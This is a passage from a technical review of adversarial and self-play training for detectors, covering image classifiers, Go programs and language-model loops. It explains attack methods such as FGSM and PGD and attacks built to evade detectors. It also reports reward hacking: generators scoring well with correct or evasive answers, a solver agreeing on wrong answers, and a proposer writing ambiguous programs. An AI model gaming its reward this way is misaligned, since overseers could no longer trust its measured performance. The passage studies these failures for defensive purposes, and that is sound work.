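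A phishing filter can cycle in the same way. Suppose it can examine only one feature closely without flagging too many harmless messages, and the generator can use links, attachments or telephone numbers. After retraining on links, the filter catches all of them but misses every attachment the generator uses next. After retraining on attachments, it misses telephone numbers, and once it has retrained on those, links work again. In every round, the filter gets excellent test results on the attacks it was just trained on.

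The usual remedy is training against a population, in which the system saves earlier opponents and trains each new version against all of them instead of only the newest. In rock-paper-scissors, the cycle fills the saved collection with equal shares of the three moves. Against that mixture, each move wins, draws and loses equally often, so the player gains nothing by switching to any one of them, and choosing among the three at random is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. A filter trained on the full archive likewise has to handle links, attachments and telephone numbers together. If one model can do that within its false positive limit, the cycle ends. Otherwise, the filter will catch some of each kind instead of all of one.

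The protection covers only opponents in the collection. If the collection is half rock and half paper, the best choice is paper, which beats rock and draws with paper but loses every game to scissors.

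## Experiments with image classifiers, image generators and Go programs

Several research teams have trained a model on attacks computed against that same model, found that it resisted them, and then broken it with a slightly different attack. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2024 and used image classifiers or game-playing programs, which are not detectors. They are still some of the cleanest evidence on brittleness, because the researchers usually knew the right answer for each example, so wrong labels are seldom the main reason a model failed.

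### One-step and many-step attacks

The min-max formula calls for the most damaging permitted alteration of every training image, and an exact search for it would take far too long. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheapest approximation. It first computes the gradient, a list that gives for each pixel the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. It then moves every pixel by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

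$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

If the slopes stayed the same as the pixels changed, the loss would rise by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. For three pixels with slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the rise is only 0.08. But even the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, have 3,072 colour values each, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

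The many-step search mentioned with the min-max formula is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It recomputes the slopes after each small step of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y))\big)$$

If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the clip operation moves it back to that limit. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points within the limits and keep the most damaging result.

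PGD finds stronger attacks than FGSM, but each step adds about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that training a CIFAR-10 classifier took 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD, using the same engineering shortcuts for both. On larger datasets the difference can be days, so researchers kept trying to make training on one-step attacks work.

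### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the classifier correctly classified 76.6% of clean photographs and 86% to 89% of attacked ones. The attack no longer worked, because it made the photographs easier to classify.

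They attributed this to the use of the true label $y$ in the FGSM formula. The method changes the image in such a simple and regular way that the classifier could learn to infer the label from the change, which they called label leaking. It disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class the classifier considers least likely, which doesn't require the true label. Accuracy on attacked photographs was then 72% to 73%, below the 77.3% on clean ones.

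This explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never used the true label. The paper attributes the effect to one-step training in general and says that after such training, a small step in the direction of the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Avoiding label leaking did not make the classifier robust. With $\epsilon$ set to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the classifier trained on least-likely-class attacks was right on 73.9% of images attacked in one step. An automatic release check that used only this training attack would have approved the classifier, but the many-step version of the attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of an ordinary classifier that had never trained on attacks. Against another many-step attack, the trained classifier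 was right on 23.2% of images, slightly fewer than the ordinary classifier's 25.9%.

### Gradient masking

A classifier can lower its loss on one-step attacks either by becoming robust or by gradient masking, which is changing the shape of the loss around each image so that the gradient points in a useless direction.

Suppose that the attacker may change the pixel by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and that the loss is

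$$L(\delta)=2-0.5\,\delta+2\,\delta^3$$

With the pixel unchanged, the loss is 2 and the slope is −0.5. FGSM therefore sets $\delta=-1$, which lowers the loss to 0.5 and helps the classifier. The worst change is $\delta=1$, which raises the loss to 3.5. If an attack starts with a random move to 0.5, the slope there is +1, and the other half of its step takes it to the worst point. A random move to −0.5 would only lead back to zero, so it helps to try several starting points.

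In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found this kind of distortion in the ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class attacks. The classifier misclassified 22.0% of clean photographs and 26.6% of those altered by its own one-step attack, so it seemed almost fully protected. One-step attacks computed on a different, undefended classifier raised the error to 36.3%. A random step followed by one gradient step, within the same total limit, raised it to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the classifier's own gradient.

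Adversarial training had also weakened the attacks that the classifier generated. One-step attacks computed on an ordinary version of the classifier caused another undefended classifier to misclassify 39.2% of the images, compared with 31.1% for attacks computed on the adversarially trained version. Tramèr and Kurakin's team compare this to reward hacking. The comparison fits because the training score measured success against self-generated attacks, and the classifier raised it partly by generating weak ones.

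One-step training failed with more than one classifier. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that it caused severe label leaking and gradient masking on ImageNet, and a similar problem on two sets of smaller images when large alterations were allowed.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed computing some of the training attacks on other classifiers that stay fixed. The classifier in training cannot weaken those attacks, so it can lower its loss on them only by getting better at handling them. They tested the method with attacks computed on further classifiers that had played no part in training. The error under the most damaging of these attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while the error on clean photographs rose from 22.0% to between 23.6% and 24.2%. But many-step and random-start attacks, which an attacker with full access could compute directly on the new classifier,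 worked about as well as before.

In a 2017 competition, the defence that won the final round classified 95.3% of images correctly on average over all the submitted attacks, but as few as 11.8% against some individual attacks. Another entry, which randomly altered each image before passing it to a classifier from Tramèr and Kurakin's team, classified at least 53.6% correctly against every attack. An attacker who can choose the method will choose one that works, so a defence's lowest score is a better guide to its security than its average.

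### Sudden and gradual overfitting

Wong and colleagues showed that one-step training can work, but that small changes in the procedure determine whether it does. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against alterations of up to 8/255 of the pixel range and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
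| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In the failed runs, accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly to zero during training, even on the training images. The team called this catastrophic overfitting. It could not be detected from accuracy on clean images, as the first and third rows show, and the classifier with the highest clean accuracy in the table had no robustness.

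Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that one-step attacks from the original image change each pixel by the full amount or not at all, so the classifier never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random start makes the total alteration smaller on average, and that the gradient is more reliable over short distances. When the limit was raised to 16/255, random-start training reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training on PGD attacks.

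*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the success of fast adversarial training to the classifier's ability to recover from collapse. Its experiment left out the random start and ran a few batches of PGD training whenever the classifier collapsed. The classifier collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while the standard method with a random start overfitted after about 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise found that a random start only postponed the collapse, from the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

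Delaying this failure does little to help a system that retrains indefinitely, but a program can easily detect it. Wong and colleagues decided when to stop training early by measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images, which requires no human judgement. The check works because PGD is stronger than the one-step attack used in training. A phishing filter would need an equally dependable stronger attack for its test, which is harder to find for text because a program cannot shift every word by a small amount.

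Many-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy keeps rising on attacked training images but begins to fall on attacked images outside the training set. One possible explanation is the wrong labels that Dong, Liu and Shang studied, because a classifier that trains for long enough can memorise individual mistakes. The usual precaution is to keep the version that did best on a separate set of attacked images. For this to work, someone must have set aside images with trusted labels, and the attacks must resemble those that will be used against the classifier.

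Enlarging the permitted alterations to cover more attacks eventually makes wrong labels unavoidable. If the pixel values of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 differ by at most $d$ at any point, the image halfway between them differs from each by at most $d/2$. Once $\epsilon$ reaches $d/2$, the training objective requires the classifier to call that image both a 3 and an 8. The labels can go wrong well before this point, as they did in the 2020 experiments by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues.

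### Detectors trained on fakes they made themselves

Two of the experiments used detectors, and both detectors trained on altered images that the system had made and labelled automatically. Only one experiment computed its alterations to attack the detector.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, built a detector to protect face recognition systems, such as those used for payments. An adversarial face is a portrait altered to make such a system misidentify the person. To detect these faces without collecting any, the team took real portraits, left half unchanged and altered the rest with three kinds of artificial noise. The first changed individual pixels at random, the second changed small blocks of neighbouring pixels together, and the third added soft patches of colour around features such as the eyes and mouth.

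A detector trained on a single real attack can do badly against others. One trained on FGSM faces caught 99.9% of PGD faces, but only 49.2% of those made by TIM, a gradient-based attack designed to evade defences. It caught none of the faces made by Adv-Makeup, which uses a generative adversarial network to disguise the alteration as make-up. A detector trained on Adv-Makeup caught 98.5% of Adv-Makeup faces, but only about a fifth of those made by most other attacks.

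The artificial noise did much better. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image. An AUC of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing. On one collection of portraits, AUC was at least 99.7% for each of eight gradient-based attacks. On a second, more varied collection, it ranged from 91.7% to 99.7%. For the two attacks based on generative networks, it was 96.6% and 89.7%. When the team replaced the artificial noise with FGSM faces and kept the rest of the design, AUC for those two attacks fell to 52.1% and 50.8%.

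All three kinds of noise were necessary. With the pixel noise alone, a simpler detector scored 99.6% against FGSM but 64.5% against TIM. With the block noise alone, it scored 98.9% against TIM but 81.4% against FGSM. The colour patches worked best against Adv-Makeup, at 85.5%, but poorly against the gradient-based attacks.

These results are good evidence that varied, roughly realistic fakes can prepare a detector for attacks missing from its training data. The noise also doesn't depend on the detector, so training cannot weaken it as it weakened the attacks on the ImageNet classifier. However, the attacks were unseen only in that the training data contained no examples of them. The designers used their knowledge of how such attacks work to shape the noise, a form of human oversight that a loop running alone would lack. Wang and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector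 and tried to fool both it and the face recognition system. They add that what the detector learned is hard to transfer to other kinds of image. An AUC also does not directly measure how many genuine customers the system would turn away at a given setting.

Lapid and colleagues tested their detectors of tampered images against attacks meant to fool both the classifier and the detector, a test that the face detector did not undergo. An attack must fool both because a negligible alteration would get past the detector without changing the classifier's answer. The detectors were first trained on ordinary PGD images, which are made to fool a classifier, and told them apart from clean images almost perfectly. With each detector set to flag 5% of clean images by mistake, the attacks on both classifier and detector succeeded on average about 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% of the time on a collection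 of house-number photographs.

Retraining on such attacks cut their average success rate to between 0% and 2%, and no detector in the test let through more than 6%. Detectors trained on attacks that combined the two goals in one way also withstood attacks that combined them in another, even when the attacks targeted classifiers other than the one used in training.

That is a much better outcome than one-step training produced, but every attack in the test followed gradients and stayed within 16/255 of the pixel range. The test did not include larger alterations, stickers placed in the scene, rotated images or attacks that search without gradients. Lapid and colleagues noticed that attacks on the retrained detector made progress for a few steps and then got stuck, which they took as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking could produce the same pattern. One could distinguish the two by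 computing attacks on a separately trained detector and trying them on this one, as Tramèr and Kurakin's team did with classifiers.

### When the discriminator forgets

A detector that trains against a generator that is also learning may stop recognising earlier attacks. In a generative adversarial network, the detector, called the discriminator, normally trains on real images and the generator's latest output. If it stops recognising fakes from an earlier stage, its training loss does not increase, because the batch contains none of them.

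Suppose real images score about 0 on some feature and the first fakes score 3. The discriminator learns to reject anything above 1.5. The generator, which only has to get below that line, later produces images that score −3. After training on those, the discriminator rejects anything below −1.5 and accepts the original fakes as real. Even if the old fakes had stayed in the training set, a single threshold couldn't have rejected both kinds of fake without also rejecting real images.

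Forgetting does little harm when the aim is to produce pictures, because developers usually discard the discriminator once the generator is good enough. When the detector is the product, forgetting allows the cycling described earlier. The usual remedy is to keep old attacks in the training set, and experiments with the board game Go have tested how well this works.

### Go programs retrained on the attacks that beat them

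The strongest Go programs learn by self-play, in which they play against themselves and train on the results. They are not detectors, but they avoid one of the main difficulties of self-adversarial training, because the rules determine who won and so give every game a correct label without human help. Any remaining weakness must have a cause other than wrong labels, such as too little variety in the games.

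*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) revealed a weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs can defeat it, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo fails to defend until it is too late. One of the researchers learned to carry out this cyclic attack by hand.

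In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of fixing the weakness and trained new adversaries against each repaired program. A Go program's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in "visits" to possible positions. KataGo plays better than any human from about 64 visits per move.

| Repaired program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
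|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on known cyclic positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with further positions added | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine automatic rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
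| New program built on a transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer made the first repair. From December 2022, a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from handwritten positions that resembled the cyclic attack. This stopped the original adversary. But a new adversary, trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo, found the gift attack, which sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo apparently fails to account for a rule against repeating earlier positions, which prevents it from capturing one stone back, even though it was trained under that rule and receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. After the developer added positions from this attack and from a newer cyclic one, the researchers trained another cyclic adversary that won more than half its games.

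The second repair comes closest to an unsupervised loop. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won over 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, rather than forgetting them as a discriminator can. The researchers attributed this to a training set large enough to hold games against all of them.

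The retrained KataGo still lost to new attacks. The last adversary in the series won 42% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another adversary, which had never played against the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. The loop had made KataGo harder to beat, and attackers needed more computing power than before, but it had not removed the weakness.

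All the adversaries from the nine rounds used rings of stones, which varied in size, location and the stones inside them. A human beginner who has learned the danger once can avoid it in all these forms. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea, even though it had thousands of correctly labelled games to learn from. A phishing filter could likewise learn to catch every fake parcel notice its generator had written but miss one with a different layout.

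For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The team trained a new program from scratch using a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached professional strength but lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the new program searched 512 positions per move. This suggests that the convolutional design is an unlikely cause and that the problem comes from self-play, where a program faces only opponents with the same weaknesses.

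Protecting KataGo against any one known attack took little computing power. Finding attacks to train on took 18 times as much as the defence over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, if someone finds a way to generate varied ones with less computing power. They also note that each adversary practised against a frozen program, whereas a detector that changes every day would not give attackers a fixed target. They suggest defences that update while the attacker is still learning, but did not test any.

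## Experiments with language-model detectors and self-set tasks

The rules of Go determine who won each game, but text has no such rules, so a self-training loop for text needs another way to judge results, such as human labels, an answer key, a program that runs code or a second language model. The results of the experiments depend heavily on which method is used.

### A detector trained against its own inventions

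Chatbots often answer questions from documents supplied with the question, and some of their claims are hallucinations, meaning that the documents contradict or don't support them. Yang and colleagues trained a detector to catch hallucinations by pitting it against a generator that learned to write them. Both started from the same small language model.

The detector was first trained on RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The generator began with only an instruction to write plausible but wrong answers. Its questions came from HotpotQA, a public question set with reference passages and correct answers.

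Each round then had two halves. In the first, the team froze the detector and trained the generator by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. To score an invented answer, a program ran the detector on it ten times with some randomness. If $a$ is the share of runs in which the detector flagged the answer, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=0\\ 1-a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

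A generated attack that the detector catches in six of ten runs earns a reward of 0.4, and one that it catches in only one of ten earns 0.9. An attack that it never catches earns 0, since the detector would learn little from an example it always gets wrong.

In the second half, the team froze the generator and trained the detector. The generator's answers were all labeled "hallucinated", and the program kept only those with a positive reward. It added an equal number of faithful answers, which the base model wrote and the program checked against HotpotQA's answers. The detector received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one.

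The team tested a version with 4 billion parameters on LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven test sets. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100. In a control experiment, the generator stayed frozen while the detector received the same amount of training.

| Test and generator | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven sets, generator retrained | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
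| Average of eleven sets, generator frozen | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| RAGTruth set only, generator retrained | 93.5 | 92.4 | 88.1 |
| RAGTruth set only, generator frozen | 93.5 | 92.4 | 79.4 |

With the frozen generator, the detector lost all of its first-round gain in the second round and ended almost nine points below its starting score. On one of the eleven sets, its score fell by nearly 22 points in that round. Yang and colleagues conclude that the generator has to keep improving, because otherwise what it invents becomes too easy to teach the detector anything. That explains why the detector would stop improving, but not fully why it got so much worse.

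With the retrained generator, the detector's scores rose on eight of the eleven sets over the two rounds, did not change on one, fell by 0.3 points on another and fell by 5.4 points on RAGTruth. The fall on RAGTruth matters because the detector's human labels came from that collection. It may be self-induced drift, with the detector moving away from what it learned from those labels. The detector may also have stopped relying on some patterns that worked only on RAGTruth and had inflated its first score. An automatic release check based on the average score would have approved both rounds.

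A second experiment gives better evidence about RAGTruth, although its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. It used a 7-billion-parameter model and the collection's own test. Average F1 was 70.1 after training on the human labels, then rose to 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 over three rounds of self-play, with a smaller gain each round. The detector caught more hallucinations, with recall rising from 63.1% to 72.4%, but precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%.

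Other self-training loops level off similarly. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that two mathematics models trained on self-generated labels improved over the first three iterations, the smaller from 37.1 to 40.3 points and the larger from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations brought small gains or losses, which Yu's team attributes to accumulating label errors.

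### Full reward for useless examples

The generator can get a high reward without producing a hallucination. If it writes a correct, well-supported answer and the detector wrongly flags that answer in one run out of ten, the generator gets a reward of 0.9, more than it would for most real hallucinations. The system then labels the correct answer "hallucinated", and the detector learns to flag correct answers. The generator can do this kind of reward hacking without any change to the scoring program.

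Yang and colleagues added two gates to prevent it. An answer passes the first if it doesn't contain HotpotQA's correct answer. The program searches for the exact words and asks the base model whether the correct answer appears under another name. An answer passes the second if it mentions a person, place or other named thing found in neither the question nor the documents. The generator earns a reward only if its answer passes at least one gate.

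The generator then began exploiting another loophole by writing evasive answers. One example in the paper is a question about the year of death of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. An evasive answer names William Crookes and describes him as active in the mid-19th century, but doesn't give the year he died. It passes the first gate because the correct year is missing, yet it contains no hallucination. The team therefore set a reward of −1 for refusals and evasive answers, which the program detects by searching for keywords and prompting the base model.

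To test these safeguards, the team removed them in turn, scored 500 new outputs for each version, and read ten of them.

| Version of the reward | Real hallucinations among ten read | Average reward | Outputs kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and penalty | 9 | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| Gates, no penalty | 7 | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
| Penalty, no gates | 0 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

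Without the gates, the generator received full reward and every output qualified for training, but none of the ten outputs that a person read was a hallucination. Choosing a version by average reward alone would have selected the worst one.

With only ten outputs, a result of nine in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. The penalty's apparent benefit could therefore be chance, but the difference between nine and zero could not. The published formula can give at most 0.9 with ten runs, and the paper does not explain how the average reached 1.000. The paper also doesn't report training a detector on the ungated outputs, so the damage they would have done is unknown.

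The gates limit what the generator learns to write. An answer that gives the correct name but a false reason for it, and introduces no new names, fails both gates and earns no reward. The detector would therefore train on few such answers, which could make it brittle. It improved on most of the eleven test sets, which suggests that this problem was not severe, but the team did not test for it separately.

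### What "without external supervision" leaves out

Yang and colleagues describe their method as working "without external supervision", which is true in that no stronger language model supplied labels or explanations. But people had labelled the RAGTruth passages used to train the first detector and supplied the HotpotQA answers that the gates depend on. The program that recognises names was also an existing tool from outside the loop.

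The 7-billion-parameter detector learned to explain its verdicts by training on explanations it had written itself. Human labels still determined which explanations it trained on, because the program kept only those that led the detector to all the passages people had marked.

The same base model, fine-tuned directly on those human labels without explanations, scored 78.9 on RAGTruth, well above the 74.3 that the explaining detector reached after three rounds of self-play. One round of self-play then raised the simpler detector's score to 80.5. Self-play therefore improved a detector already trained on good human labels, but the experiments give no reason to think it could have replaced those labels.

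A phishing filter would be harder to protect this way, because no answer key lists which newly written emails are phishing.

### Is the gate or the reward more important?

Designers can respond to reward hacking by improving the reward or by controlling which examples enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches using a model that solves problems it sets itself. The model is not a detector, but the experiment separates the two approaches unusually well.

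A single language model with 4 billion parameters served as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicted what the program would print. A gate ran each program twice and admitted it to training only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, every proposal in a readable format entered training.

The team used two rewards for the solver, one for predicting the program's real output and the other for agreement among the solver's 16 answers to the same problem. Under the agreement reward, if twelve answers are "7" and four are "9", each "7" receives 0.75 and each "9" receives 0.25, whatever the program prints. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed more often. The team measured failure against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

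The team repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Every valid expression has exactly one result, so no problem can be ambiguous. The table shows the trained solver's accuracy.

| Proposer's problems checked against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
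| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, training succeeded with the gate and collapsed without it under every reward. The third row is the most surprising, because accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 even though neither role ever received the real outputs. The gate guaranteed only that each problem had a definite answer. Presumably the solver's most common answer to such a problem was usually right, so agreement was a usable substitute for correctness.

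With the gate off, the solver rewarded for agreement learned to increase its reward without solving the problems correctly. Within about 200 training steps, its 16 answers to a problem agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong. Bad problems did not lower its reward. The reward was highest on ambiguous problems, because agreement was easiest to reach on them.

The solver rewarded for real outputs failed instead because the proposer began writing programs whose output could change from run to run, for example by depending on a random internal ordering. These programs had no single correct output, so rewarding the solver for matching one was meaningless.

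This second failure did not occur in the artificial language. Solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy there even without a gate, although they did not clearly improve. The paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate is therefore too broad, since a reward based on the truth was enough to prevent collapse when the environment could not produce ambiguous problems. A detector that trains on self-generated labels has no such reward, so it resembles the solver rewarded for agreement, which fell below its starting accuracy in both languages when the gate was off.

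Pu and colleagues also report that when the solver was rewarded for agreement, checking the proposer against real outputs sped up the collapse on the Python task. They attribute this to the checked proposer writing clean problems, on which the solver's answers converge more quickly. In the artificial language, however, the same combination ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 when the proposer relied on its own claims. The evidence that checking does harm is therefore limited to the speed of collapse on the Python task.

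### How much may leak through

Real gates are imperfect, so the team also tested a leaky gate that admitted every valid program and a chosen share of those that had failed the check. The proposer relied on its own claims, and the solver relied on agreement.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement on training problems and its accuracy began to widen, growing from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on separate test problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate but was 0.004 at 40%.

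This collapse did not show in a broader test score that averaged in other programming tasks. At the 40% leak, that score was 0.329, slightly above its pre-training value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at the 70% leak. A release check that required each new version to match the original on the broader score would have passed a solver that had lost nearly all its ability at the task it was training on. The gap on the training problems gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires correct answers, which an interpreter supplied here. A phishing filter would need trusted labels instead.

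The share of bad examples in the training set depends on how many proposals are invalid as well as on the leak rate. If 50 of 100 proposed programs are invalid, a 40% leak admits 20 of them alongside the 50 valid ones, so bad programs make up 20 of 70 admitted examples, or about 29%. That share grows if the proposer starts writing more invalid programs, so a loop can magnify the effect of a fixed leak. Pu and colleagues cite a theory of learning from noisy checks on a fixed set of tasks, which predicts that learning becomes harmful only when the check is worse than random. That never happens at a leak rate below 100%. Their loop collapsed at a much lower leak rate, and they attribute the difference to leaked problems influencing what the proposer writes next.

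The exact thresholds may not be reliable. In a further run, the team kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy was 0.420 at step 450 and 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.674 and 0.686 under the strict gate. A run with the same leak from the beginning had reached 0.668, so either the timing of the leak matters a great deal or single runs vary widely.

Even with the strict gate, the solver stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training set. Letting some invalid programs through did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside instead.

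A related method works on one hard problem at a time. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had a model write easier programming problems related to a target problem, practise on them and then attempt the target. The share of correct solutions to the target rose by 35 percentage points, although the method had no way of checking those solutions. It did not help when the original model almost never solved the target. Like the hallucination detector, the method relied on another kind of outside help. A Python interpreter ran the reference solution to every practice problem, and a filter removed problems whose solution crashed or always gave the same output.

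Its proposer's reward also leaves less room for reward hacking. If the solver succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|$$

A problem solved in half of the attempts gets a reward of 1, and one solved in a tenth of them gets 0.2. The reward for inventing hallucinations would be 0.9 for an example as hard as the second problem. Wrongly labelled examples tend to be ones that a good detector almost always gets "wrong", so a reward that peaks at medium difficulty would probably be lower for them.

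### Attacks that become easier

Many decisions about text require judgement, so an interpreter cannot check them. For example, an AI financial adviser may have to follow the rule "do not selectively omit material information", and leaving out three words can turn a compliant answer into a violation. In *PENUMBRA*, Rhodes (2026) tested a red-team loop, in which a program attacks a system to find its weaknesses, on eleven such rules. The generator wrote answers that broke a rule, and two language models judged them using written checklists.

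Rhodes used the share of cases in which the two judges disagreed to measure how close answers came to the boundary between compliance and violation. A preliminary test on 77 compliant answers supports this measure: the judges disagreed on none of the clear cases, 3.2% of the cautiously worded ones and 9.1% of those written to be borderline. Their stated confidence was useless as a measure because it stayed at about 0.93 for all three groups. Disagreement is also a weak signal, since the judges still agreed on ten out of eleven borderline answers.

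Over the first four rounds of the loop, the rate of disagreement fell from 13.3% to 8.1%, 5.2% and then 3.8% as the attacks moved away from the boundary. It rose to 10.0% in the fifth round as they partly returned. Rhodes attributes this to the loop rewarding attacks for evading the judges and for being new, neither of which pushes them towards the boundary.

These percentages come from small samples. Each round had at most 88 answers, eight for each of the eleven rules, so the fall from 13.3% to 3.8% means that disagreements dropped from roughly twelve to three. The fitted trend was downward for all eleven rules. If the rules were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 2,000 trials, but they shared the same generator and judges, so the true probability is higher.

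The loop also rewrote its judges' checklists after they missed a violation. The detector therefore changed in response to its own errors, but this is not retraining because the models' parameters stayed the same. The false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 18.2%, while recall rose by 3.4 percentage points. For 1,000 compliant answers and 1,000 violations, that means 156 more false alarms and 34 more violations caught.

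The changing checklists also made it hard to tell whether the attacks were improving, so Rhodes judged the attacks from all rounds by the first round's checklists. By this fixed standard, detection rose from 86.7% to 93.1%, which meant the attacks had become easier to catch even though the loop had appeared to be making them harder.

Letting the generator read the judges' reasoning also had no measurable effect once Rhodes corrected for a difference present in the first round. Attacks evaded the judges 24.5% of the time when the generator could read the reasoning and 12.4% when it could not, but a gap of the same size had existed before the generator received any feedback.

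*PENUMBRA* is a workshop paper with one author, who also wrote the rules for the study. No human experts checked the judges' decisions. Five rounds are too few to show whether the rise in the last round was noise or a recovery. The measured increase in false positives is also uncertain, because one of the two judges in that comparison had already screened the compliant answers using the original checklists, which probably made the starting rate of 2.6% look lower than it was.

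Using attacks closer to the boundary is only a partial solution, because these examples could be the most useful for training but also have the least certain labels. Rhodes built a search that moves attacks closer to the boundary and found pairs of answers, one compliant and one not, that typically differed by 14 words. Another language model judged 41% of the supposedly compliant answers to be violations, compared with 2% of ordinary compliant ones. Rhodes recommends using the pairs as tests, not as training data.

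### A safety classifier that reports steady gains

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DuoGuard, a detector of harmful text in several languages. It screens users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Public labelled examples are mostly in English, so the team used a generator to produce examples in other languages.

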